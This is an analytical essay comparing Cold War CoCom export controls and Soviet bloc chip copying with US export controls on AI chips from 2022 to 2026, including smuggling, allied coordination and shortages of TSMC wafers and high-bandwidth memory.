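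The main chips in the smaller ES computers show how difficult it was to copy American designs. Soviet engineers tried to reproduce Texas Instruments' 7400 series of circuits. Their first published diagrams were identical to the American ones, but later versions had an extra transistor. A transistor in the original design tended to switch off slowly, and American manufacturers fixed this by adding traces of gold to exactly the right part of the chip. Soviet factories probably could not place the gold so precisely, so their engineers changed the circuit instead. The new chip was about as fast as the basic American one. The CIA judged that the Soviet manufacturing process was similar to the American one of five to seven years earlier, though it could not rule out that the Soviet engineers had borrowed an older design from another American company.

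East Germany's one-megabit memory chip, the U61000, came much closer to the frontier, at least in the laboratory. In 1977 the ruling party's Central Committee learned that the country was up to nine years behind in microelectronics, and it responded with industrial espionage and billions in research spending, according to Marotz (2021), in *GDR 1 megabit memory chip*. In 1986 the government commissioned the chip from a research centre in Dresden, which worked with the optical firm Carl Zeiss Jena. The country's leader, Erich Honecker, received one at a public ceremony on 12 September 1988. Staff had swapped the original for a similar part shortly beforehand, according to the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C*.

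By then, Western firms had been mass-producing such chips for two years. Measured by the date of the first working chip, East Germany had closed most of the gap in 11 years. But the Dresden centre made the chip only in small quantities, and each would have cost about 100 times as much as a Western one.

A hundredfold difference in cost could mean a very low yield. If a wafer cost the same to process in Dresden as in the West and held the same number of chips, the cost of a working chip would be inversely proportional to the yield. A yield of 50 per cent in the West and 0.5 per cent in Dresden would then account for the whole difference. The real yield in Dresden was probably higher, because a small pilot line also has high costs per wafer and spreads its development budget over few chips. Even so, East Germany was much further behind in making the chip than the two-year difference in dates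 suggests.

### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose a copy goes on sale T years after the original, and the best machines double in performance every D years. Their performance doubles T/D times before the copy goes on sale, so the copy starts behind by a factor of 2^(T/D).

With a doubling time of two years, a round figure for chips, a copy that takes three years starts behind by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, and one that takes ten years starts behind by a factor of 32. IBM first produced System/360 machines in 1964–65, and the Soviet copy, the ES-1020, reached limited production in about 1973. The copy therefore took roughly eight years and started behind by a factor of about 2⁴, or 16.

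A copied computer falls further behind the frontier the longer it stays in production. The CIA thought the Soviet Union would need about seven years to recover its investment in the ES series, as Western firms did with theirs. If the frontier doubles every two years, a Western machine that started there would be behind by a factor of 2^3.5, or about 11, after seven years, while a copy that started eight years late would be behind by 2^7.5, or about 180.

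A country that always copies with the same delay stays behind by the same proportion. The second round of ES computers suggests a similar delay, or a slightly longer one. IBM's System/370 machines appeared in 1970–71. Soviet factories were shipping their counterparts in late 1979, but these still lacked the System/370's most important new feature, virtual memory, which lets a program use disk storage as if it were main memory.

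With a two-year doubling time, every two years of delay double the shortfall, whether the cause is an export ban or a ministry that takes two years to approve a factory. Soviet designers also lost time because their chip industry developed alongside the computers instead of ahead of them. Przhijalkovskiy says an average computer took at least three years to design, by which time its main components were out of date.

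The formula compares a copy with the best machine in the world, so it cannot show that copying was a mistake. Whether it was depends on how long the Soviet Union would have taken to develop an equally good machine by itself. The formula is also of little use for judging weapons that need only a certain amount of computing, because a missile with an adequate guidance chip is no less accurate when someone else has a better chip.

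### How far behind was the bloc?

In a 1980 study, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union was about seven years behind the West in general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s. It expected the gap to grow, so that Soviet users in the late 1980s would have machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* gives two well-known American estimates for electronics. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated that controls had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

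In 1988 a National Research Council committee under Goodman estimated that the Soviet Union was about five to ten years behind in many computer technologies (Reppert 1988, *Panel Urges More Flexible Controls On Computer Exports*). The table's last column gives each lag as a shortfall, calculated with a two-year doubling time.

| Estimate | What it measured | Lag in years | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
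| CIA, mid-1970s | General-purpose computers | About 7 | 11 times |
| East German party report, 1977 | Microelectronics, at worst | Up to 9 | Up to 23 times |
| Mountain, 1978 | Lead in electronics that controls helped create | 2–5 | 2–6 times |
| Pentagon, mid-1970s | Microelectronics | 10–12 | 32–64 times |
| Pentagon, mid-1980s | Microelectronics | 4–6 | 4–8 times |
| National Research Council, 1988 | Many computer technologies | 5–10 | 6–32 times |

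These estimates measure different things, so they do not form a single trend. A country can make a few good chips for missiles while its offices use very old computers. The Pentagon, which saw the gap in chips shrinking, and the CIA, which expected the gap in computers to grow, could therefore both have been right.

Mountain's figure is harder to reconcile with the Pentagon's. If the lead in microelectronics fell steadily from 1975 to 1985, it would have been about eight to ten years in 1978. Mountain may have meant only the part of the lead that came from the controls, which would then account for between a fifth and three-fifths of it. But he may have meant the whole lead, or electronics more broadly, and one official's estimate of his own programme is too little evidence for that conclusion. The Pentagon also had an interest in its figures, since a lead that had halved through theft was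 a strong argument for tighter controls.

Dates for particular products are less impressive evidence of the Soviet lag, but they are easier to check. American firms had been making 32-bit microprocessors, which handle data in units of 32 bits, since 1984. Markoff reported that visiting Soviet designers said in the summer of 1988 that theirs were still prototypes and that mass production was two years away, which implied a lag of at least six years. That forecast proved optimistic. Goodman and colleagues reported at the end of 1992 that Russian industry had still not made a single-chip microprocessor as complex as Intel's 386, which dated from 1985.

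### When the copying ran out

Functional duplication worked best when a computer contained thousands of simple chips that an engineer could replace with other simple chips. As Western firms packed more of the machine into each chip, a country that could not make dense chips had fewer ways to duplicate it. By 1984 the largest IBM computers and their Japanese rivals used gate arrays, chips that a manufacturer makes in a standard form and then wires for each customer. Przhijalkovskiy writes that Soviet industry did not mass-produce gate arrays until the third round of ES computers was ending.

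IBM was also moving parts of its operating systems out of published software and into proprietary microprograms. In 1980 the CIA expected this to push Soviet collectors towards stealing directly from IBM, because building a compatible machine would require information that was no longer in any manual.

In 1991 Soviet factories were still producing improved copies of the IBM 370 and Digital Equipment's PDP-11 and VAX, but Soviet officials admitted that their industry could no longer make the chips needed for further copying. The National Academies subpanel thought laboratories might have samples of more powerful parts, but it found no evidence that factories were making dense logic chips, high-capacity memory or custom chips in industrial quantities. The Soviet Union was also losing the technical help of its East European partners.

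According to Goodman's 1992 paper with Russian colleagues, Soviet and Russian factories could not reliably mass-produce chips with features smaller than 1.5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), which limited them to about 30,000 transistors per chip. By then, Western factories were putting well over a million transistors on a chip.

### Weak incentives or missing tools?

*Hard Then, Harder Now*, by Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, argues that the Soviet economy did more than CoCom to keep the country behind. In their account, the Soviet Union had excellent engineers and obtained much of the Western technology it needed, but could not absorb it or spread it from one industry to another. Factory managers had little reason to adopt new equipment, because it would disrupt production and might make them miss their output quotas, while the rewards for success were small. Customers could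 not switch suppliers, and a manager who needed an unusual part had no easy way to order it from another industry.

The historian Chris Miller argues that the Soviet strategy of copying was bound to fail, because the West had moved on by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a production line. The economist Philip Hanson's best evidence that the Soviet system was at fault comes from chemicals. Soviet ministries could buy Western chemical plants openly, so the embargo can't explain why they remained dependent on foreign suppliers. In one case, Soviet managers made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and how many turns to make. Hanson still thought CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power.

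Goodman and colleagues judged the supercomputer controls highly effective, but they considered only whether forbidden machines got through, so their finding does not really contradict Lind and Mastanduno. A government can withhold a machine without being the main cause of the buyer's backwardness. Goodman and colleagues also saw a benefit in forcing adversaries to get technology at greater cost and with more delay and uncertainty, even if they eventually got it.

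Goodman blamed more than the embargo. In 1988 he told Markoff that poor manufacturing, uneven quality control, and social and political factors had held back Soviet computing. His later paper with Russian colleagues named cumbersome political and economic structures and an inadequate technology base as the two main obstacles. Soviet policy also added to the isolation by keeping Western components out of supercomputers.

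The CIA had already offered both explanations in a paper that looked ahead to 1975. It said that CoCom and American policy had so far denied the Soviet Union the means to mass-produce integrated circuits and precise circuit boards, and that the Soviet system was slow to turn good science into products. The CIA thought that if the Soviet Union could buy modern equipment and know-how, it might be able to make a suitable business computer by 1975, but that this would still be a copy of one American industry had mastered in 1964.

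The controls and the Soviet system probably made each other's effects worse. Poor tools lowered yields and made good chips scarce, and planners gave those chips to the military, leaving few for civilian computer makers. If a smuggled machine broke, a Soviet factory often could not call the supplier as a Western factory could, and it had trouble getting spare parts from Soviet firms that had their own quotas to meet. The embargo also gave planners more reason to be cautious about relying on Western suppliers, since a manager who depended on one could lose it after the next political crisis.

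Suppose a Soviet chip factory has half the tools it needs and gets half as much from each as a Western firm would, so it produces a quarter of what it could. Output would rise to a half if CoCom ended the embargo, or if the government reformed the factory while the embargo stayed. Doing both would raise it to the full amount. Each change alone adds a quarter, but together they add three-quarters, so a third of the total gain depends on making both changes. Real factories are more complicated, but wherever two obstacles multiply in this way, there is no single correct way to divide the lag between them.

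Software is only a partial test of whether the Soviet system kept the bloc behind. Much of what IBM published was legally available, and the bloc still took as long to adapt it as IBM had taken to write it, which suggests that the system was at fault. But the embargo may have slowed this work too, because programmers need a computer to test their work on. Levin says that Soviet programmers first got regular access to a System/360 in 1970, by travelling to East Germany, and that their own institute started up a second-hand one in 1971.

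Like the Soviet Union, East Germany had a planned economy and faced the embargo. But its ES-1040 was somewhat faster than the nearest IBM model and had circuit boards close to Western quality, while the Soviet ES-1050 was often out of order. The CIA credited East German engineering skill and access to West German technology. So planning did not make good work impossible, although East Germany's experience with the megabit chip suggests that skill and access were not enough to mass-produce advanced components.

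High-priority Soviet projects are the best evidence that missing tools and components mattered. Supercomputer designers had more support than most civilian industries, and they worked hard to make up for weak chips with unusual designs and clever programming. The 1992 paper, written by Russians, says this worked very well for the most important applications. But the designers still could not get dense, reliable chips in quantity. Money and political attention had not solved the problem, which suggests that they lacked equipment and know-how. A healthier industry might have developed its own equipment, though, so the Soviet system was partly responsible even here.

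The National Research Council's committee also thought tools were holding the Soviet Union back by 1988. It warned that the Soviets were now so far behind that some diverted Western technology could help them "tremendously" if they used it directly in production. It therefore wanted controls to concentrate on advanced chip production lines, along with supercomputers and design systems.

CoCom relaxed its controls in 1990, too late to show whether they or the Soviet system had kept the bloc behind. As Western personal computers became available, Soviet demand for domestic ones collapsed, and companies from more than a dozen countries signed agreements to ship or assemble the Western machines. Soviet customers evidently preferred the imports, but Moscow was loosening its own rules at the same time and giving customers more control over their budgets, which makes the effect of the controls hard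 to separate.

A better test would use a Soviet chip factory that had a nearly complete set of Western tools. At least one may have existed, since Lind and Mastanduno report that firms based in the United States and West Germany helped build the most advanced Soviet plant. Comparing its yield records with those of a Western factory using the same equipment would show how much the Soviet system lowered yields. Records from Soviet plants that lacked the equipment would then show how much the tools helped.

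## How do today's AI hardware controls differ from CoCom?

Under CoCom, a member could sell an embargoed good only if every other member consented. Today the United States writes its own controls on AI hardware, grants its own exceptions, and uses American law to restrict foreign companies whose governments may not have agreed. Very few companies make the most advanced chips and tools, which helps the United States. But China is a much bigger customer than the Soviet bloc was, it can retaliate, and its companies are better at using the technology they get.

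### American controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export licensing office, announced the first broad controls, which restricted advanced chips, some chipmaking equipment, and goods for certain supercomputers and chip factories. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later. Since then, the US government has both tightened and loosened its policy.

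| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | New performance limits for chips; licences for 43 more countries; more tools covered |
| December 2024 | 24 more types of tool, high-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made goods covered |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing plan, never enforced |
| Spring 2025 | Nvidia's H20 chip and American chip-design software restricted |
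| August 2025 | H20 and software sales permitted again |
| December 2025 – May 2026 | Licences approved for 879,868 AI chips for China |
| November 2026 | Remote use of chips controlled; worldwide plan formally withdrawn |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned worldwide controls on AI hardware in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The plan would also have controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced AI models. Companies and allied governments protested, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the plan.

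Washington can now trade away a control on AI hardware on its own, though it still expects Japanese and Dutch toolmakers to turn down Chinese orders. Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, designed the H20 to stay within the limits for China, but President Trump's administration restricted it anyway in April 2025. By August it had reversed the decision, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. Carter had also used a computer sale for an unrelated purpose when he cancelled the TASS order. But if the H20 had been on CoCom's embargo list, Washington would have had to ask the other members before releasing it.

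The largest known set of licences came later. Brian Mast, a Republican congressman, published the records on 19 November 2026 under the Export Control Reform Act, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) announced. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips. BIS approved 879,868, or about 26 per cent. Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. Both are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, as CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) also emphasised. However, some approved buyers were added to the list only after getting their licences.

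The entries in the U.S. records are permissions rather than deliveries, and are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

### The November 2026 rule

American law already required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips went to a third country. But a Chinese company could rent the same chips from a foreign data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence if the exporter knows that a data centre will provide such companies with a "significant" amount of computing power. (The text refers to "super intelligence" chips, because an executive order told agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".)

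"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's theoretical speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the limit is about 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres count together if operators have linked them to work as one. A Chinese company might still stay below the limit by renting from several unconnected operators, but this would be awkward for training one large model because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

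Like CoCom's computer limits, this limit is a fixed number in an industry that changes quickly. When chips become twice as fast, half as many will be enough to reach it.

Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Sales to American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports them. Factories and packaging firms have fewer ways to show that a customer's advanced chip falls outside the controls.

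The administration does not seem to have been united on this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency announcing its own rule. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes divisions over foreign chip sales and officials preparing for a Chinese response in the week of the president's trip.

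### What the allies restrict

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips, and it cannot sell them to China. Since September 2023 the Dutch government has also required licences for the more capable of ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. A former American official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands had agreed to limit its exports only "under significant duress". When the US government criticised ASML for filling Chinese orders for DUV machines, the Dutch government said it would not get involved.

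In July 2023 Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. It has avoided naming China as the target, and it resisted an American request to restrict chemicals, of which it is a major exporter. In 2025 the Trump administration was asking the Japanese and Dutch governments to stop their companies from servicing machines in Chinese factories. ASML would have to break contracts that include maintenance.

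South Korea had no comparable law in 2025, though its companies had cut sales of advanced chips to China to comply with American rules. Taiwan added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its export control list in June 2025. The Biden administration gave waivers to TSMC of Taiwan and to Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea so they could keep sending restricted technology, except the most advanced, to their own factories in China.

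The United States announced its controls before its partners announced theirs, and Chinese companies used the time in between to stockpile DUV machines, chips and chemicals. In CoCom, a new listing applied to all members at the same time, even if some enforced it badly.

### The foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959, applies American export controls to certain foreign goods made with American technology, even if they contain no American parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended it considerably in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls*.

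Suppose a factory in Taiwan uses an American etching machine to make an AI chip for a Chinese customer. Because the chip was made with American technology, the factory needs an American licence to ship it to China if it is of a controlled type, even if Taiwanese law allows the export. A company that ships without a licence could be fined or lose its supply of American machines, spare parts and software. The threat is serious because almost every chip factory in the world needs at least some of these.

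A related rule covers foreign goods with American parts, but normally only if the American content exceeds a minimum share of the product's value. In October 2023 BIS reduced that minimum to zero for some advanced lithography equipment. The Rhodium Group, a research firm that Lind and Mastanduno cite, thought the December 2024 rule could give Washington jurisdiction over a tool if it contained a single American chip.

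Washington uses these rules in place of allied consent. Reagan tried something similar with his 1982 pipeline order, which the allies defied. Defiance would be harder for a chipmaker today because it needs American supplies for as long as its factory runs. Even if its government ordered it to honour a Chinese contract, that government could not make an American company send the spare parts.

In the November 2026 rule, BIS also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under American export law. This resembles the Battle Act's threat to cut off aid, though access to American chips and markets may be harder to replace than aid. No president ever carried out the Battle Act's threat, and the new one could also go unused, because carrying it out would hurt countries whose help the United States needs.

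Companies can also respond by removing American technology from their products. Lind and Mastanduno report that American satellite makers' share of the world market fell from 63 to 41 per cent between 1998 and 2005, after similar restrictions encouraged foreign firms to do this. Other things also changed over that period, and redesigning a satellite is easier than equipping a chip factory without American tools. But allies have more reason to try to replace American technology each time Washington uses the rule.

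### How the two regimes compare

| | CoCom | AI hardware controls |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Few for supercomputers, many for smaller computers | One for EUV machines, few for the best AI chips |
| Shared threat | Military alliances against the Soviet Union | Strongest in the United States; Japan also worried; weaker in Europe |
| Trade with the target | At most 10 per cent of members' trade | Top trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
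| Common institution | Weekly meetings, shared lists, unanimous consent | Separate negotiations; Wassenaar members decide for themselves |
| Extraterritorial rules | Re-export licences; the 1982 order, which failed | The foreign direct product rule, central to the system |
| Target's power to retaliate | Limited | Large, especially over critical minerals |
| Target's use of technology | Slow, with poor mass production | Fast in many industries |

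Lind and Mastanduno argue from this comparison that today's controls will weaken over time. They think controls tend to expand, goods leak, allies quarrel, and China adapts far better than the Soviet Union did. They accept that supply was concentrated among friendly countries in both periods, but think almost everything else is now less favourable to Washington.

### Do controls keep expanding?

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, promised a "high fence" around a "small yard", meaning strict controls on a few critical technologies. Lind and Mastanduno give three reasons to expect the yard to grow:

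- China deliberately shares technology between its companies and its armed forces, so officials can find a military reason to restrict almost anything.
- Foreign policy crises lead to new controls. After a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Washington blacklisted six Chinese aerospace firms.
- American politicians accuse each other of being soft on China, and nobody gets much credit for removing a control.

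AI hardware controls have expanded since 2022, but CoCom's history does not support a general rule that export controls keep expanding. CoCom's embargo list shrank by more than half in the 1950s, and members released many ordinary computers from control in 1985 and 1990.

The recent American record is also mixed. The administration extended its controls to rented computing power in the same month that Congress learned of licences for nearly 900,000 chips. Companies can therefore face longer and more complicated rules while the government withholds less from China.

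Some of the growth in controls also has a better justification than Lind and Mastanduno allow. In October 2023, for example, BIS added 43 countries to its list, partly because some with little chip industry had shown an unusual rise in chip trade. Otherwise, traders could have kept routing chips through those countries. Each such change does make more work for licensing staff and gives another government a reason to complain, which is what concerns Lind and Mastanduno.

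### How much leaks?

AI chips are easy to smuggle. According to a report that Lind and Mastanduno cite, the chips usually fit in a shoebox, so smugglers can move enough of them to build a supercomputer. American officials say that Chinese and Russian buyers can set up a shell company within days, while investigators may need years to expose it. Students at Tsinghua University told a researcher that they got restricted American chip-design software through back channels or special licences.

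Military buyers have also obtained restricted chips. The New York Times found that more than a dozen Chinese state-linked organisations had bought them. The Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs nuclear weapons, obtained advanced Intel and Nvidia chips. Versions of those chips were on sale on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site.

The largest figure for smuggled goods in *Hard Then, Harder Now* is $1 billion of Nvidia chips, which journalists traced to China in the early months of Trump's second term. If each cost $25,000 to $40,000, that is roughly 25,000 to 40,000 chips. The table compares this estimate with other quantities.

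| Quantity | Chips |
|---|---|
| Smuggled, early 2025 (estimated from $1 billion) | 25,000–40,000 |
| Huawei's capacity in 2025, at most | 200,000 |
| Licensed for China, December 2025 – May 2026 | 879,868 |
| Requested for China | 3.4 million |

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress the Huawei figure in June 2025. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and Huawei is not China's only chip designer. The rows also cover different periods and chips of different power. Even so, the smuggled chips that journalists found amount to only about 1 per cent of the number companies later asked to send, and BIS approved at least 20 times as many as journalists found. Total smuggling was surely higher, perhaps much higher, since reporters find only part of any illegal trade.

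Whether smuggling thousands of chips matters depends on the buyer. A weapons laboratory may need only a few thousand, and export controls are unlikely to stop it from getting them for long. A company that trains and runs leading AI models for millions of users needs hundreds of thousands, so smuggling on that scale would not make up for losing legal supplies. CoCom was more successful at controlling supercomputers, partly because even one missing machine was easy to notice.

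Renting chips remotely has no real equivalent in CoCom's history, because the chips never reach the forbidden buyer. In 2023 Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia's A100 from cloud services, including American ones. In 2024 the Biden administration began asking providers to identify and report their foreign customers, but licences became compulsory only in November 2026. Nobody seems to have published a reliable total for the computing power Chinese companies rent, but for large AI developers renting could easily have mattered more than smuggling.

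U.S. lawmakers are also examining whether officials mishandled the Megaspeed case, a diversion investigation in Singapore involving Nvidia, and House Democrats want records of it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exporters check where AI chips end up. It would allow several methods, including inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips.

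One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a nearby server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has made a round trip of at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. It cannot be in Beijing, some 4,500 kilometres away. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because the network may be busy. The method would also not detect a Chinese customer using the chip remotely.

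The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says staff from Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

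The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, and supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In mid-November, Congress was still negotiating over the chip provisions, and a final text was expected in December.

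The March version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and it lists "periodic" audits as one option. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the buyer could move the evidence first. Rehman is a blogger with no legal background, but the objection is sound. Commerce officials had the same problem with supercomputers in the 1990s, when they made no short-notice visits.

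### Will the allies hold together?

Lind and Mastanduno expect quarrels among allies to get worse because allied economies depend on China. The chairman of SK Hynix said his company would not recover from giving up the Chinese market. China can also punish countries directly. It supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony, and has repeatedly restricted mineral exports in response to American controls. It has warned South Korea not to send American military contractors any equipment containing Chinese rare earths.

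The strongest reason to doubt the forecast in *Hard Then, Harder Now* is that the United States needs very few governments to agree. CoCom had to keep 17 members together, and there were still capable suppliers outside it. The Dutch government can block sales of EUV machines on its own. *Hard Then, Harder Now* lists many leaks, but none involves an EUV machine, whereas the Soviet bloc acquired hundreds of chipmaking tools. This is good evidence that concentrated supply helps controls work, but only for EUV, since Chinese companies bought many DUV machines while sales were still allowed.

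Depending on so few governments also has a drawback. If the Netherlands changed its policy, no other ally could make up for it. China would need to persuade or intimidate only one government, and China has more to offer than the Soviet Union ever did.

Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein, who study export controls, have proposed a new multilateral regime that they call "CoCom's daughter". Lind and Mastanduno oppose it because it would force countries such as South Korea to choose sides openly. CoCom's history partly supports their objection, since some of its own members doubted that a formal organisation would survive. But a few supplier countries could meet regularly and keep common lists without a treaty, as CoCom did. Such an arrangement might have reduced the stockpiling.

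### China's adaptation and the value of delay

Chinese companies are far better at using foreign technology than Soviet factories were. China now accounts for about 80 per cent of the world's solar cell exports and supplies a similar share of lithium-ion batteries. SMIC has used DUV machines to make 7-nanometre and 5-nanometre processors, when TSMC's best were at 3 nanometres. Huawei put a 7-nanometre chip in a phone in 2023. In January 2025 the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a model that experts compared with OpenAI's, although DeepSeek had trained it on fewer and less advanced chips.

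Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the controls may even be speeding up Chinese innovation. Companies short of chips have learned to write more efficient software. But they could presumably have used that software on better chips too, and the requests for 3.4 million American chips suggest that buyers did not see scarcity as a benefit. Huawei, however, gains customers when Nvidia cannot sell. The controls can therefore help China's chip industry while hurting its AI companies, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

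Lind and Mastanduno also argue that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because of its own economic system, so denying it technology did less than people assumed. Goodman and colleagues, who thought highly of the supercomputer controls, would probably give CoCom more credit. But even if Lind and Mastanduno are right about the Soviet Union, controls could matter more against a more capable country. In the earlier example, a Soviet factory has half the tools it needs and is half as efficient as a Western firm. The missing tools would raise its output by a quarter of its potential, but they would raise a fully efficient factory's output by half of its potential. The same embargo therefore reduces the efficient factory's output by twice as much, until it finds or builds substitutes.

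The controls do seem to be imposing such costs. SMIC's yields are much lower than TSMC's. One AI expert estimated that a Chinese firm might need 3,000 of Nvidia's H800s, a chip made for the Chinese market, to match 1,000 H100s. If performance doubles every two years, a threefold disadvantage equals about 3.2 years of progress (2 × log₂ 3 ≈ 3.2). But a rich company can make up the difference sooner by buying three times as many chips and paying for the extra electricity, if someone will sell it the chips. Limits on each chip's performance therefore mainly raise the company's costs, and only a shortage of chips would stop it from making up the difference this way.

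Even leaky controls can therefore be worth having if the delay they cause covers an important period. Chris Miller compares them to throwing sand in the gears. The benefit shrinks as China learns to make its own tools, which it is trying hard to do. Huawei is building a research centre for chipmaking equipment with about 30,000 employees, many of whom used to work for ASML and the leading American toolmakers.

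## What does the record predict as the AI hardware bottleneck shifts?

At the end of 2026, the scarcest input for AI hardware makers worldwide is capacity in the most advanced factories of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and memory is nearly as scarce. For Chinese AI chipmakers, the scarcest input is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CoCom's record suggests that governments will be late to control whatever is scarce, and that small parts will get past the controls. Controls on the largest chipmaking tools should last longer, although only the ban on selling extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to China has properly tested that prediction.

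### What limits output worldwide

Making an AI processor requires every stage of supply, so the stage with the least capacity limits output. Suppose there are enough wafers for 10 million processors a year, enough memory for 10.5 million and enough packaging for 12 million. The industry can make 10 million. With 20 per cent more wafers, output would rise by only 5 per cent, because memory would then run out. These numbers are invented, but the real stages also seem to have similar capacities, which may be why informed people disagree about which one limits output.

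The AI hardware bottleneck has shifted more than once since 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from a research group that estimates how many parts the big American chip designers use, dates a packaging shortage to late 2024 and early 2025. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon were taking nearly all the output of TSMC's main packaging method, CoWoS, which sets processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC added capacity, and memory became the bottleneck during 2025. Processor wafers were less of a problem then, because the four designers used only about 11 per cent of the world's leading-edge wafers and could outbid phone makers for more.

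Most of that slack disappeared in 2026, when the main AI chips moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) forecast that AI would take just under 60 per cent of the process's output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. TSMC had also run out of factory space for more machines. The paper estimated that giving AI firms a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones would allow about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin processors, but making them would also require more memory and packaging.

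*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that TSMC was short of its most advanced wafers and of packaging. On 4 December its chairman, C.C. Wei, said it had no wafers left to allocate and that toolmakers' slow deliveries were starting to limit its expansion, according to Eastmoney's *台积电魏哲家：晶圆产能已无额外分配空间 设备交付不足制约扩产* (2026). In July, TSMC had told investors that it foresaw no bottlenecks, and that it planned to spend $60–64 billion that year and add three 3-nanometre factories (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Wei has a reason to blame suppliers when customers complain, but his statement is probably true, because it was awkward to contradict what the company had told investors five months earlier. If so, the wafer shortage limits TSMC's output now, and slow tool deliveries limit how fast that output can grow.

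Other analysts think memory is the tighter constraint. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* argues that chip designers are now waiting mainly for their share of HBM, and cites a forecast that TSMC's packaging shortfall would shrink from about 20 per cent to 10 per cent during 2026. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says memory shortages could last through at least 2027. The evidence that wafers are the tighter constraint is newer and comes from TSMC, which allocates them. But TSMC makes no HBM, so it isn't the best source on how scarce memory is.

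The bottleneck can also differ between companies. I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* reports that Nvidia secured wafers, packaging, memory and the special glass cloth for circuit boards early, while parts delays held Google back. Interconnect also faces shortages. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) reports that Broadcom, an American maker of network and AI chips, has named optical components and printed circuit boards as limits. Many of the newest network chips also need 3-nanometre wafers, so they compete with processors for the same factories.

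| Stage | Main suppliers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (United States) trail | No spare advanced wafers |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Very scarce, probably through 2027 |
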